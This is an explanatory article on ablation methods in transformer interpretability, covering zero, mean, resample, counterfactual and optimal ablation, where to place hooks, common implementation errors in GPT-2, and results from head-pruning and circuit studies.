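# Zero, mean and direction ablation: testing which parts of a language model cause a behaviour

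## How a language model adds up the work of its parts, and what removing one can show

Ablation means running a trained language model without the contribution of one of its parts and measuring how the output changes. Researchers use it to find out which parts cause a given behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name or refusing a request. It is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a model does by the computations inside it. The simplest form, zero ablation, sets a part's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many texts, and related methods substitute other values. Direction ablation leaves every part running and deletes a single direction from the vectors that pass between them. All of these methods rely on the fact that the parts of a transformer, the dominant design for language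 models, add their outputs together.

### From text to logits

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. An embedding first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The heads work in parallel and carry information from one token position to later ones, while the MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers have studied closely, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

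A few heads have functions simple enough to state in a sentence. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) described heads that raise the score of the next item in an ordered sequence. Given the vector for "Monday", such a head raises the score of "Tuesday", and given "January", the same head raises the score of "February". They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

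Heads and MLP layers do not replace the vector they work on. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each token position the residual stream. Writing a₁ for the output of the first attention layer, m₁ for the output of the first MLP layer, and so on up to layer n, the total after the last layer is

final residual stream = embedding + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + aₙ + mₙ

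Each attention term is itself a sum of one term per head. Transformers are usually described as stacking the heads' results and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that you get exactly the same output if you cut that matrix into one block per head, multiply each head's result by its block, and add the products. So a single head, a whole attention layer and an MLP layer can all count as components, each with its own term in the sum. The activation of a component or of the residual stream is its value on a particular input.

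After the last layer, the model normalises the total, dividing it by a measure of its size. An unembedding matrix then converts the result into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to sum to one. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a single logit means little on its own and researchers usually compare two.

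The best-known comparison comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small picks the next word after an opening like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Its main metric was the logit difference: the score for the right name, Mary, minus the score for the wrong one, John. This averaged 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) gives almost the same figure, 3.55, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gave it an average probability of only 49%, because many other words could follow "to". The logit difference deliberately ignores those other words and measures only the choice between the two names.

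One part of a transformer can be removed because each layer adds its output to a sum. The other terms are still there, and the vector still has the right shape. If each layer's output replaced the one before, deleting a layer would leave the next with no input. The unembedding is also linear, so each term in the sum contributes separately to every logit. Normalisation complicates this a little because its divisor depends on the whole vector, so removing a large term can rescale the contributions of all the others. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) held the divisor at its value from the intact run, which makes the logits exactly linear in the component outputs.

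### Intervening instead of observing

To ablate a component, a researcher first runs the model on an input and records a metric. The same input then goes through a second time. When the computation reaches the chosen component, the researcher overwrites its output with a fixed value and lets everything after it recompute from the altered stream. The result is

effect = metric in the intact run − metric in the ablated run

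averaged over many inputs. A positive effect means that the component was helping. (Some papers, *The Hydra Effect* among them, subtract the other way round.)

In the theory of causation, setting a component to a chosen value is called an intervention, written do(component = value). The component no longer depends on what came before it, and every other rule in the system stays the same. Neural networks suit this kind of experiment unusually well. An epidemiologist has to guess at the causal graph and can rarely intervene on it. McGrath and colleagues observe that someone studying a network knows the whole graph, including every parameter, can intervene as often as they like and can read every variable at once. However, the parameters have no labels to show what each one is for.

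Watching a component gives much weaker evidence of its effect than removing it. A head may attend strongly to the name "Mary" without the prediction depending on that head. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace the field's turn towards ablation partly to a 2019 finding by Jain and Wallace that very different attention patterns could produce identical predictions.

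A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's activations. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later component reads. Arora gives an extreme case in the blog post *The Hittite problem*. If a model stored each word only as its entry number in the vocabulary, a powerful enough probe could still pick out the nouns by memorising a lookup table, and its success would reveal nothing about the model. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to test them.

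### Direct and total effect

There are two ways to remove a term from the sum. The first is to take the final sum from the intact run, subtract the term and recompute the logits, keeping every other component's output fixed. The resulting change in the logits is the component's direct effect. The second is to rerun the model without the term, so that the outputs of later components can change too. This gives the total effect, which is what an ablation ordinarily measures.

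A toy model has three components, A, B and C, and no normalisation. On a task about names, A adds 2 to the logit difference. B takes A's output as input and adds half as much, 1. C works independently and also adds 1. The embedding adds nothing, so the intact logit difference is 4. Subtracting only A's term leaves 2, so A's direct effect is 2. Setting A to zero and rerunning the model also reduces B's output to zero and leaves only C's 1, so A's total effect is 3. The difference between the two effects, 1, is A's indirect effect, which passes through B. On a second task, completing a list of weekdays, A and B add the same amounts as before and C adds nothing, so the intact logit difference is 3.

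| Component set to zero | Direct effect, names | Total effect, names | Total effect, weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A component's total and direct effects can differ widely in real models. McGrath and colleagues ablated each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, because nearly all their influence ran through later layers. The last layers had only direct effects, because there was little after them to influence. A component acting at an earlier token can affect the prediction only if an attention head carries its output forward, so its direct effect on that prediction is zero however much the model depends on it. The total effect can also be smaller than the direct effect when later parts offset some of the loss, which is called self-repair.

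Direct effects can be negative. Wang and colleagues measured them for each attention head in GPT-2 small, counting routes through MLP layers as direct. Only a few heads in the final layers had large effects. Three of them pushed strongly towards the right name and two strongly against it.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A part is necessary for a behaviour if removing it reduces the behaviour. It is sufficient if it produces the behaviour alone or when added where it was absent. Barez and colleagues measure both as fractions. Their necessity score is the share of the metric that disappears when the part is ablated, which is 3/4 for A on the names task. Their sufficiency score is the share that remains when everything except the part is ablated. A alone keeps 2 of the 4 units, or 1/2, because B is ablated, while A and B together keep 3/4. These fractions only make sense for a metric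 whose zero means that the behaviour is absent. For a logit difference, zero means that the two names are equally likely, and the value can be negative.

The distinction between necessary and sufficient matters most for circuits. A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers propose as the mechanism behind a behaviour. Ablating only the circuit tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour, while ablating everything else tests whether it is sufficient. Wang and colleagues used the second test to evaluate their proposed circuit of 26 heads for the names task, but they left every MLP layer running. Their results are therefore evidence that the heads are sufficient when the MLP layers work normally.

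A sufficient circuit can score higher than the whole model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, a circuit for the same task reached a logit difference of 3.62, compared with 3.55 for all of GPT-2 and an average of −1.97 for 100 randomly sampled circuits with the same number of heads. This can happen because some heads make the right answer less likely, so ablating them raises the score.

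A failed necessity test is harder to interpret than a passed one. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time, the model still did the names task well except when they knocked out the first layer. When they knocked out all the later MLP layers together, the model could no longer do the task. The later layers were therefore necessary as a group, though no single one was. Someone who had run only the single ablations might have concluded that the task hardly involved these layers.

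Finding that a part is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour may explain little about it, because the model may need that part for everything. Specificity is the further requirement that removing the part harms that behaviour more than others. In the toy model, removing A has by far the largest effect on the names task, but it harms the weekday task just as much. Removing C has a smaller effect on the names task, and that effect is specific to names.

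Real circuits often resemble A. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, then ablated each task's circuit and tested the model on every task. For circuits made of heads and MLP layers, found with one standard method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a second method, the gap was 5.4 points. Circuits made of individual neurons inside the MLP layers were far more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but few of the same neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next. The coarser circuits had passed a necessity test for most of the tasks, so a large drop in accuracy is a poor reason to name a component after the task used to find it.

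### Early history

Researchers first removed directions from word embeddings, tables that give each word one fixed vector. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) took the differences between ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", found the main direction the differences shared, and subtracted each gender-neutral word's component along it. Crowd workers judged 19% of the embedding's top 150 "she"–"he" analogies to be stereotyped before the change and 6% after it, while scores on standard benchmarks moved by less than half a point. This edit did not test what a model uses, because a table of vectors has no later layers to rerun. Barez and colleagues describe the next steps. In 2020 Ravfogel and colleagues removed a concept by fitting a linear probe, projecting out the direction it found and repeating the process. In 2021 Elazar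 and colleagues applied that method inside language models and measured the change in behaviour, an approach they called amnesic probing.

Ablating components has precedents in neuroscience and engineering. Lesion studies infer the function of a brain region from what a patient or animal loses after damage to it, a parallel that McGrath and colleagues note. In engineering, pruning deletes parts of a network that contribute little. Kadem and Zheng single out two 2019 studies of attention heads. Voita and colleagues trained a model with a switch on each head and a penalty for relying on more heads. Michel and colleagues set the output of each of the 144 heads in BERT, an earlier language model, to zero in turn and found that most contributed very little to its performance.

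## Setting a head's or layer's output to zero

Zero ablation is usually the easiest ablation to run because it needs no extra data to supply a replacement value, but it is also easy to get wrong. An attention head's result passes through a matrix that it shares with the other heads before it reaches the residual stream. The matrix's output combines the results of all the heads, so overwriting numbers there, instead of in the head's result before the matrix, also removes part of what the other heads contribute.

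### Where to intervene

In GPT-2 small, the residual stream at each token position is a vector of 768 numbers. For each position, every attention head computes 64-number value vectors from the residual stream at that position and earlier ones, then takes a weighted average of them. The layer joins the averages from its 12 heads end to end into one list of 768 numbers (12 × 64). It multiplies this list by a 768-by-768 matrix, the output projection, adds a bias (a fixed vector learned in training) and adds the result to the residual stream.

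Each number that leaves the projection can depend on all 768 numbers that enter it, and so on all 12 heads. Before the projection the heads still occupy separate slices. Counting from 0, head h fills channels 64h to 64h + 63, so head 3 fills channels 192 to 255. To zero head 3, a researcher sets those 64 channels to zero and lets the projection run as usual. Writing z₃ for the head's 64 numbers and W₃ for the 64 rows of the matrix that multiply them, the layer's output is

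z₀W₀ + z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + z₃W₃ + … + z₁₁W₁₁ + bias

and setting z₃ to zero removes exactly one term. Some researchers define a head's output as the 64 numbers in z₃ and others as the 768 numbers in z₃W₃. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, point out that the choice makes no difference to zero ablation, because zeroing z₃ makes the product zero too.

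Zeroing a whole attention layer is simpler. The researcher sets all 768 output numbers to zero after the projection, just before they are added to the residual stream. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small expands its 768 inputs to 3,072 hidden values, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down to 768 numbers. The researcher zeroes those last 768. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, multiplied the output of each head and MLP layer by 1 to keep the component or by 0 to remove it.

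Zeroing a head's or layer's output doesn't change the model's weights. Researchers normally use a hook, a function that runs at a chosen point in the computation and can overwrite the values there. To zero a head, they attach a pre-hook, which receives a module's input, to the output projection. To zero a layer, they attach a forward hook, which receives a module's output, to the layer itself. Removing the hook restores the model's original behaviour.

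Deleting the component's matrices would give the same result, as García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) did in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*. By their formulas, a head in GPT-2 small has about 197,000 weights and an MLP layer about 4.7 million, so ablating one MLP layer removes about 24 times as much of the model as ablating one head.

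### Zeroing the wrong slice

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) audited an existing piece of ablation code and found that it zeroed a 64-channel slice after the projection instead of before it. The code raised no error because the list has 768 numbers both before and after the projection. But after the projection, the channels no longer belong to particular heads.

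A layer with two heads illustrates the damage. Each head produces one number, 3 for head 1 and 1 for head 2, and the residual stream has two channels. The projection multiplies head 1's number by (1, 2) and head 2's by (4, −1), so head 1 contributes (3, 6), head 2 contributes (4, −1), and the layer's output is (7, 5). In this example, the layer is the last one, the rest of the stream is zero, and the logit difference is channel 1 minus channel 2.

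| Intervention | Layer output | Logit difference | Effect (intact − ablated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (7, 5) | 2 | – |
| Head 1 zeroed before the projection | (4, −1) | 5 | −3 |
| Head 2 zeroed before the projection | (3, 6) | −3 | 5 |
| Channel 1 zeroed after the projection | (0, 5) | −5 | 7 |
| Channel 2 zeroed after the projection | (7, 0) | 7 | −5 |

Zeroing channel 1 after the projection removes 3 units from head 1 and 4 from head 2, and leaves head 1's other 6 units in channel 2. Head 2 supports the right answer and head 1 works against it, but someone who read the last two rows as scores for heads 1 and 2 would conclude the reverse.

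Huang compared the two methods on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. In a copying task, the model saw four common words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. Each head's score was the average drop in the log-probability of the correct word over 100 such sequences. Scores from the wrong and right methods had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Two lists of five drawn at random from 144 heads would also have no overlap about 84% of the time, so the wrong method was no better than guessing at finding the heads that mattered. On DistilGPT2, a smaller model of the same family with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again did not overlap.

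Checking the activations directly will reveal the mistake even when the scores look plausible. Huang's code runs several such checks on a small GPT-2 before any experiment starts. They confirm that the hook zeroes the requested head's slice of the projection's input and no other channel, and that detaching the hook restores the original output exactly. They also run the faulty hook and confirm that it changes the logits but not the projection's input, which is how the error can be recognised. The sum above gives two more tests. The layer's output after ablating head 3 should equal the intact output minus z₃W₃, up to rounding, and zeroing all 12 heads should leave only the bias.

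### Positions, biases, attention patterns and generated text

Even with the hook in the right place, "zero this head" can describe several experiments. Keng and Sun zeroed components at every token position, which removes them from the whole computation. A narrower test zeroes a head only at the last position, where the model makes its prediction. In the sentence about Mary and John, a head that detected the second "John" as a repeat would do so at that word, and later heads would carry the result to the last position, so zeroing the first head only at the last position would miss its contribution.

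An experimenter also has to choose whether to remove the biases. The attention layer adds its output bias once, after the projection, so the bias belongs to no single head. Zeroing all 12 heads leaves this bias in the residual stream, but zeroing the layer's output removes it. Two experiments described as removing an attention layer can therefore differ by a constant vector. Similarly, zeroing an MLP layer's hidden values keeps its final bias, while zeroing its output removes it. GPT-2 also has a bias inside each head, as part of the value vectors that the head averages. Since the attention weights sum to one, this bias adds the same vector to the head's output on every input, and zeroing the head removes it along with the part that varies with the input.

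Some researchers intervene on a head's attention pattern, the weights that determine how much the head draws from each token. Setting all these weights to zero makes the head's output zero, but researchers can also block only some of them, which is more selective. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) did this with induction heads, which look back for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came next. Ablating these heads hurt the models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt much more than ablating the same share of random heads. The researchers then left the heads running but stopped them attending to any token that had followed one similar to the current token. Performance fell about as far as with full ablation, or further, which links the loss to this particular pattern rather than to something else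 the heads do. It may have fallen further because a head cut off from its usual target can still write irrelevant information from other tokens, whereas an ablated head can't.

When a model generates text, it runs once over the prompt and then once for each new token, so the hook has to stay attached throughout. Most software also caches the keys and values (the vectors that attention reads from earlier tokens) to avoid recomputing them. If a researcher attaches the hook only after the model has processed the prompt, the new tokens will read keys and values computed without the ablation. A hook that targets a token by its position in the sequence can also fail, because each run after the first contains only one position. Huang avoided generation by giving the model the right answer together with the question and reading the probability of every answer token from a single run.

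A more drastic error is to zero the residual stream itself. Suppose the stream holds (10, −4) when it reaches a layer and the layer adds (7, 5), for a total of (17, 1). Zeroing the layer's output leaves (10, −4), but zeroing the stream leaves (0, 0), which also deletes the embedding and everything the earlier layers added. If a researcher did this at every position, the later layers would receive the same input for every prompt, so the model would always make the same prediction. This mistake is easy to make in the widely used Hugging Face version of GPT-2, because the module that combines an attention layer and an MLP layer returns the updated stream, not the amount it added. To remove the whole module's effect, the hook should return the module's input.

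### Pruning heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) did much to popularise head ablation with *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*. They wanted to know how many heads a model needs after training. They gave each head a switch that could set its output to zero, as Keng and Sun later did, and tested two models. One translated English into French, and the other was BERT, trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

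For the translation model the measure was BLEU, which scores a machine translation by its overlap with a human one. The intact model scored 36.05. Michel and colleagues zeroed, one at a time, the 96 heads that process the English sentence. Only 8 of these ablations changed the score by a statistically significant amount, and 4 of the 8 raised it. (At their threshold of p < 0.01, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 96 tests.)

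Michel and colleagues next zeroed all the heads in a layer except the best one. This had little effect in most layers. The one large exception was in the translation model, where some attention layers carry information from the English sentence to the French one. Cutting the last of these to a single head lowered the score by 13.56 points, more than a third. In the NeurIPS reviews of *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), a referee objected that they had picked the best head by looking at the test set and had reduced only one layer at a time. The published version includes a check in which they chose the heads on separate data. Keeping one head then made a significant difference in half of the translation model's layers and in none of BERT's.

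Removing heads from all layers together gave a more modest result. There were far too many combinations to try, so Michel and colleagues ranked the heads by how much a small change in each head's switch affected the model's loss (its error on the task). They then removed 10% of the heads at a time, starting with those that affected the loss least. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads and BERT 40% without noticeable harm, but performance dropped sharply after that. On a sentiment task, BERT could lose up to 60%. Kadem and Zheng credit the paper with showing that 70–90% of BERT's heads are removable, which is well above the figures the paper reports.

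Michel and colleagues called a removable head "redundant given the rest of the model", which does not mean that it does nothing. Heads that can be removed one at a time may still be necessary as a group, like the later MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the names task.

Keng and Sun found that zeroing components together can do far more damage to a current model than zeroing them one at a time. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 1,024 heads and 32 MLP layers, to choose the right definition of a medical term from five options. It got 76% right. Zeroing one head in layer 17 lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, and zeroing any other leading component on its own lowered it by at most 0.7. When they zeroed the top 20 components together, accuracy fell to the 20% expected from guessing. Removing random components did much less damage, but this comparison is a little unfair because the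 top components included MLP layers, which are far larger than heads and would rarely be picked at random.

A head may also be inactive on the test data but active on other text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B that is dormant on Wikipedia text and active on text from GitHub, a site for sharing computer code. Zeroing its value vectors, which also zeroes its output, made the model's predictions on the GitHub text substantially worse. Someone who had tested the head only on Wikipedia would have pruned it. Michel and colleagues checked for this problem by repeating their single-head ablations on a second dataset for each model. The effects of removing each head were correlated across the two datasets (above 0.5), and the most important heads tended to be the same, but many heads could still matter on only one kind of text.

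Sandoval-Segura and colleagues accounted for this dependence on context by choosing a new set of heads to zero for every input. They compared 12 ways of predicting from a head's activity whether the model could do without it, using 14 models from three families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. On average they could zero 12% of the heads while staying within 1% of the original accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The share ranged from about 6% to 21% across models. These numbers are probably somewhat too high, since they come from the best predictor for each model, chosen on the same test.

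For most of the models, the best predictor of whether a head could be removed was the size of its output relative to the other heads in its layer. Earlier work had looked for heads that direct most of their attention to the first token, a common pattern that often signals an idle head. That criterion alone would have identified fewer than 5% of heads as removable. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also ran one of the models on three texts as they grew longer, and found that the share of inactive heads changed with the context.

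An inactive head outputs almost nothing on the current input, while a redundant head may output a lot that other heads also supply. Zeroing either one leaves accuracy unchanged, so telling them apart requires measuring the size of the head's output before ablating it.

### Complete removal

Zero ablation tests what happens when a component contributes nothing. That is the right test for someone who wants to shrink a model, because the smaller model will lack the component. It is less suitable for finding out what information a component supplies, because it removes the component's entire output. A head's output usually has both a part that stays much the same across inputs and a part that varies, and only the varying part can carry information about the text to later layers.

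Removing the constant part of a head's output can itself make predictions worse. Suppose a head writes either 4 or 6 to some channel, depending on the input, and a neuron in a later MLP layer reads this value, u, and outputs max(0, 4 − u). In the intact model, the neuron always outputs 0. When a researcher zeroes the head, u becomes 0 and the neuron outputs 4. The prediction may well get worse, but some of the damage comes from a neuron that plays no part in the model's normal behaviour. The ablation score combines this damage with the damage from losing the head's information, so a researcher can't separate the two from the score alone.

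Huang acknowledges that the same problem could affect the scores from the correct method, since a head's output is never exactly zero during training. García-Carrasco and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to reduce GPT-2 small to the parts needed for completing three-letter acronyms. With zero ablation, they could remove at most about 20% of the weights (excluding the embedding and unembedding) before accuracy collapsed. They could remove more when they replaced outputs with their averages. They suggest that zeroing a component that plays no role in the task can still disturb later components that do. The risk is smallest for heads whose normal output is close to zero, like most of those that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues removed, and greatest for components that add a large constant to the stream on every input.

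## Choosing the replacement value: zero, mean, resampled or optimal

Mean ablation removes the information in a component's output but keeps the constant that later components may depend on. Write a(x) for the output on input x, and μ for its average over a chosen set of inputs, the reference distribution. Then

a(x) = μ + v(x)

where the variation v(x) averages zero over the reference distribution. Zero ablation removes both terms. Mean ablation overwrites a(x) with μ, which removes only v(x). To find μ, a researcher runs the intact model on the reference inputs, records the component's output each time and averages the results. The same split applies to a single direction in the residual stream, where a researcher can set the projection to its mean instead of to zero.

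### A head that carries no information

Suppose that head A writes c = 4 on every input. Head B writes s, which is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half. A later layer reads both numbers and outputs

s × max(0, c − 2)

so the intact output is +2 or −2, and its sign is the model's answer.

Zeroing A makes the second factor max(0, −2), which is 0, so the output is 0 on every input and gives no answer. Mean-ablating A changes nothing, because it replaces 4 with 4. Head B's mean is zero, so zero and mean ablation are identical for it, and both reduce the output to 0. Someone who ran only zero ablations would conclude that the two heads matter equally.

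Both results for A are correct. The later layer can't work unless something supplies a number above 2, so in that sense the model needs A. But head A writes the same value whatever the input, so it acts like a bias and can't help the model choose between the two answers.

### What an average effect measures

The difference between the two methods has a simple form when the metric depends linearly on the component. Suppose the component contributes w(x)·a(x) to the metric, where the readout w(x) weights each number in a(x) and the ablation doesn't change w(x). For a direct effect on the names task, w(x) is the unembedding vector of the right name minus that of the wrong one, rescaled by the normalisation, so it varies between prompts.

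Replacing a(x) with a fixed vector r lowers the metric by w(x)·(a(x) − r). Using bars for averages over the test inputs, the average effect is

average of w(x)·a(x) − w̄·r

The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. (For vectors, the covariance here is a sum over matching entries.) Setting r to 0 and then to μ gives

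zero-ablation effect = Cov(w, a) + w̄·ā

mean-ablation effect = Cov(w, a) + w̄·(ā − μ)

If the test inputs come from the reference distribution, ā equals μ and the last term disappears. Mean ablation then measures only the covariance of the readout and the output, while zero ablation measures that covariance plus the product of their means.

For example, suppose a = 5 and w = 2 on half of the inputs, and a = 3 and w = 1 on the rest. Zeroing the component causes an average drop of (10 + 3)/2 = 6.5. The product of the means is 1.5 × 4 = 6, so mean ablation causes an average drop of 6.5 − 6 = 0.5.

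If w is the same on every input, the covariance is zero, and so is the average effect of mean ablation, no matter what the component does. With w fixed at 1.5 in the example, mean ablation lowers the metric by 1.5 on half of the inputs and raises it by 1.5 on the other half, so the changes cancel in the average. Researchers can avoid this by averaging the size or the square of the change, or by choosing a metric whose readout depends on the right answer, such as the logit difference. With that metric, the output of a head that writes "Mary" when Mary is right and "John" when John is right varies with w.

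These formulas are exact for direct effects with the normalisation held fixed. For total effects they are approximations, because later layers respond nonlinearly. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, proved the corresponding result for the first-order effect of an ablation, the part that a straight-line approximation captures. They studied sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. The first-order effect of zeroing a feature is a product of means plus a covariance, and the same covariance appears in the first-order effect of mean ablation. For a substantial share of the features they examined, the covariance was larger than the product of means. This can easily happen when a feature is rarely active, because its values then vary a lot around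 a small mean.

### Choosing the reference distribution

A mean keeps what the reference inputs have in common and removes what differs between them. A description of a mean ablation experiment is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which inputs the mean was taken over.

Wang and colleagues were more interested in how GPT-2 small chooses Mary over John than in how it knows that a name should come next. Their reference sentences kept the wording of the test sentences but used three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". A name should come next in all of these sentences, so the mean keeps that information, but the names differ from sentence to sentence, so averaging removes the information about which names were used.

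The third name also lets the ablation detect a head that only signals that a name has been repeated. In every test sentence one name occurs twice, and the model has to detect this to get the answer right. Such a head writes the same vector on every test sentence, so replacing its output with the mean over those sentences would leave the signal intact and give the head an effect of zero, like head A. No name repeats in the three-name sentences, so their mean replaces the signal with what the head writes when there is no repeat. In the formula, the head's effect comes from w̄·(ā − μ), which is nonzero because the reference and test inputs differ.

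Averaging over general web text would also remove the information that a name comes next, because most web text doesn't have a name at that point. The result should then be closer to that of zero ablation.

Researchers also have to decide whether to average separately at each token position. Wang and colleagues did so within each sentence template. A head's output at "store" may be quite different from its output at the final "to". A single mean over all positions would blend these outputs, so using it at the final "to" would remove everything specific to that position along with the name, and the score would combine both losses. Averaging by position only makes sense when the prompts line up token by token, which templates guarantee. In ordinary text, the seventh token of one passage has little in common with the seventh token of another, so researchers generally average over all positions.

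The number of reference inputs matters too. Suppose that the readout is constant and the output is a single number with variance σ². If a researcher replaces it with the mean of n random reference values and measures the squared change, the average result is proportional to

σ² × (1 + 1/n)

The 1/n comes from chance error in the mean. With n = 4 it inflates the result by a quarter.

Real scores also depend on how many prompts the mean is taken over. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for the names task kept 87% of the logit difference when they mean-ablated every head outside it. Averaging over only about four prompts reproduces that figure, and larger samples give higher scores. This is probably because an average over four prompts is still biased towards the particular names in them, which are wrong answers on the test sentence. One public version of the code divides the requested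 number of prompts among the templates, which may explain why the sample was so small.

### Resample, counterfactual and optimal ablation

Resample ablation is the case n = 1. It replaces a component's output with its output on another, randomly drawn input. Its advantage is that the component actually produces this value, whereas it may never produce the mean. Head B writes +1 or −1 and never 0. If the later layer computed s², the result would be 1 whatever the sign. Resampling B would correctly leave the result at 1, but mean ablation would change it to 0. The disadvantage of resampling is that it brings in content from the other input.

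Counterfactual ablation takes the replacement from a matched input that lacks the information under study. For the names task, this can be the same sentence with other names. Another well-studied task is to complete "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. The matched prompt changes 1812 to 1801, so that all the two-digit endings are equally valid. The replacement is consistent with the rest of the computation in nearly everything except the information under study. But researchers have to devise the pairs, and the two prompts usually have to match token for token. Such pairs may be impossible to construct for a broad behaviour.

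Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed replacing the output with the constant that harms the model least. Writing M(x) for the intact model's prediction and M(x, r) for its prediction when r replaces the component's output, the optimal constant is

a* = the r that minimises the average of L(M(x, r), M(x))

The loss L measures how far the ablated prediction is from the intact one, whether or not the intact one was correct. The average loss after an ablation is called the loss gap, because the intact model's loss against itself is zero. No formula gives a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, the method that also trains the model's weights.

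An ablation is called total if the replacement value is independent of the input. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are all total. Counterfactual ablation is only partial, because the matched prompt depends on the original prompt, so its activations may carry useful information about the original.

### Deleting information and inserting misleading information

According to Li and Janson, replacing a component's output can harm a prediction in two ways. The first, deletion, removes the information the component had computed about the input. The second, which they call spoofing, inserts misleading information. The replacement may lead later layers to treat the input as a different one. It may also conflict with the information from other components and produce activations unlike any that occurred in training. Li and Janson regard only deletion as a measure of the component's importance.

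Every total ablation deletes all the information the component carried about the input. So if two total ablations give different losses, the difference must come from some effect other than deletion, and the ablation with the lowest loss is the least affected by it.

No total ablation has a smaller loss gap than the best constant, a*. To prove this, let g(r) be the average loss over inputs when the replacement is r. Any total ablation draws its replacement R from some distribution, which may be a single point, as in zero or mean ablation. Because R is independent of the input, the average loss given R = r is g(r), so the overall loss gap is the average of g(R). By definition, a* minimises g, so g(a*) is no larger than this average.

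The two heads from the earlier example illustrate the result. With the squared change in the output as the loss, the average gaps are:

| Replacement | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 | 4 |
| Mean | 0 | 4 |
| Resample | 0 | 8 |
| Optimal | 0 | 4 |

Resampling B gives the right sign half of the time, which leaves the output unchanged. The other half of the time it gives the wrong sign, which moves the output by 4, for a squared change of 16. The average squared change is therefore 8, twice what it would be with no information at all.

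Li and Janson compared the methods on the names task by ablating each attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small. Their "counterfactual mean" is a mean over sentences with random distinct names, like the one Wang and colleagues used.

| Replacement | Optimal gap as a share of this method's gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
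| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, the gap was about nine times as large with zero ablation as with optimal ablation, nearly six times as large with resampling, and three times as large with mean ablation. The methods also ranked the components differently. Zero ablation's ranking agreed least with that of counterfactual ablation, which Li and Janson consider the best of the earlier methods where suitable pairs exist. The ranking from optimal ablation, which doesn't need pairs, agreed with it most.

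### Is the excess all misleading information?

Li and Janson conclude that the excess over the optimal gap is "entirely" due to spoofing. This is true by definition if spoofing means any harm beyond the unavoidable loss of information, but less convincing if it has its ordinary meaning of false information about the input.

Head A is the clearest counterexample. Zeroing it produces a gap of 4 and the optimal gap is 0, so all 4 count as spoofing. Yet zeroing A removes a constant that the later layer needs, and doesn't make the input look like some other input. One can stretch the definition to cover this, since the later layer never sees a zero in normal use, but "misleading information" is a strange name for a missing bias. For a researcher who wants to know everything the model needs to do the task, A's contribution is part of the answer.

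The optimal constant may also understate a component's importance. Gradient descent can find a value that the component never produces, such as one that makes later neurons more sensitive to other heads and so recovers some of the lost performance. The ablation then measures the combined effect of removing the component and adding the best available patch. This risk grows with the number of ablated components. In GPT-2 small, ablating 100 components can mean fitting 76,800 numbers, 768 for each, so the loss should be measured on inputs not used for fitting.

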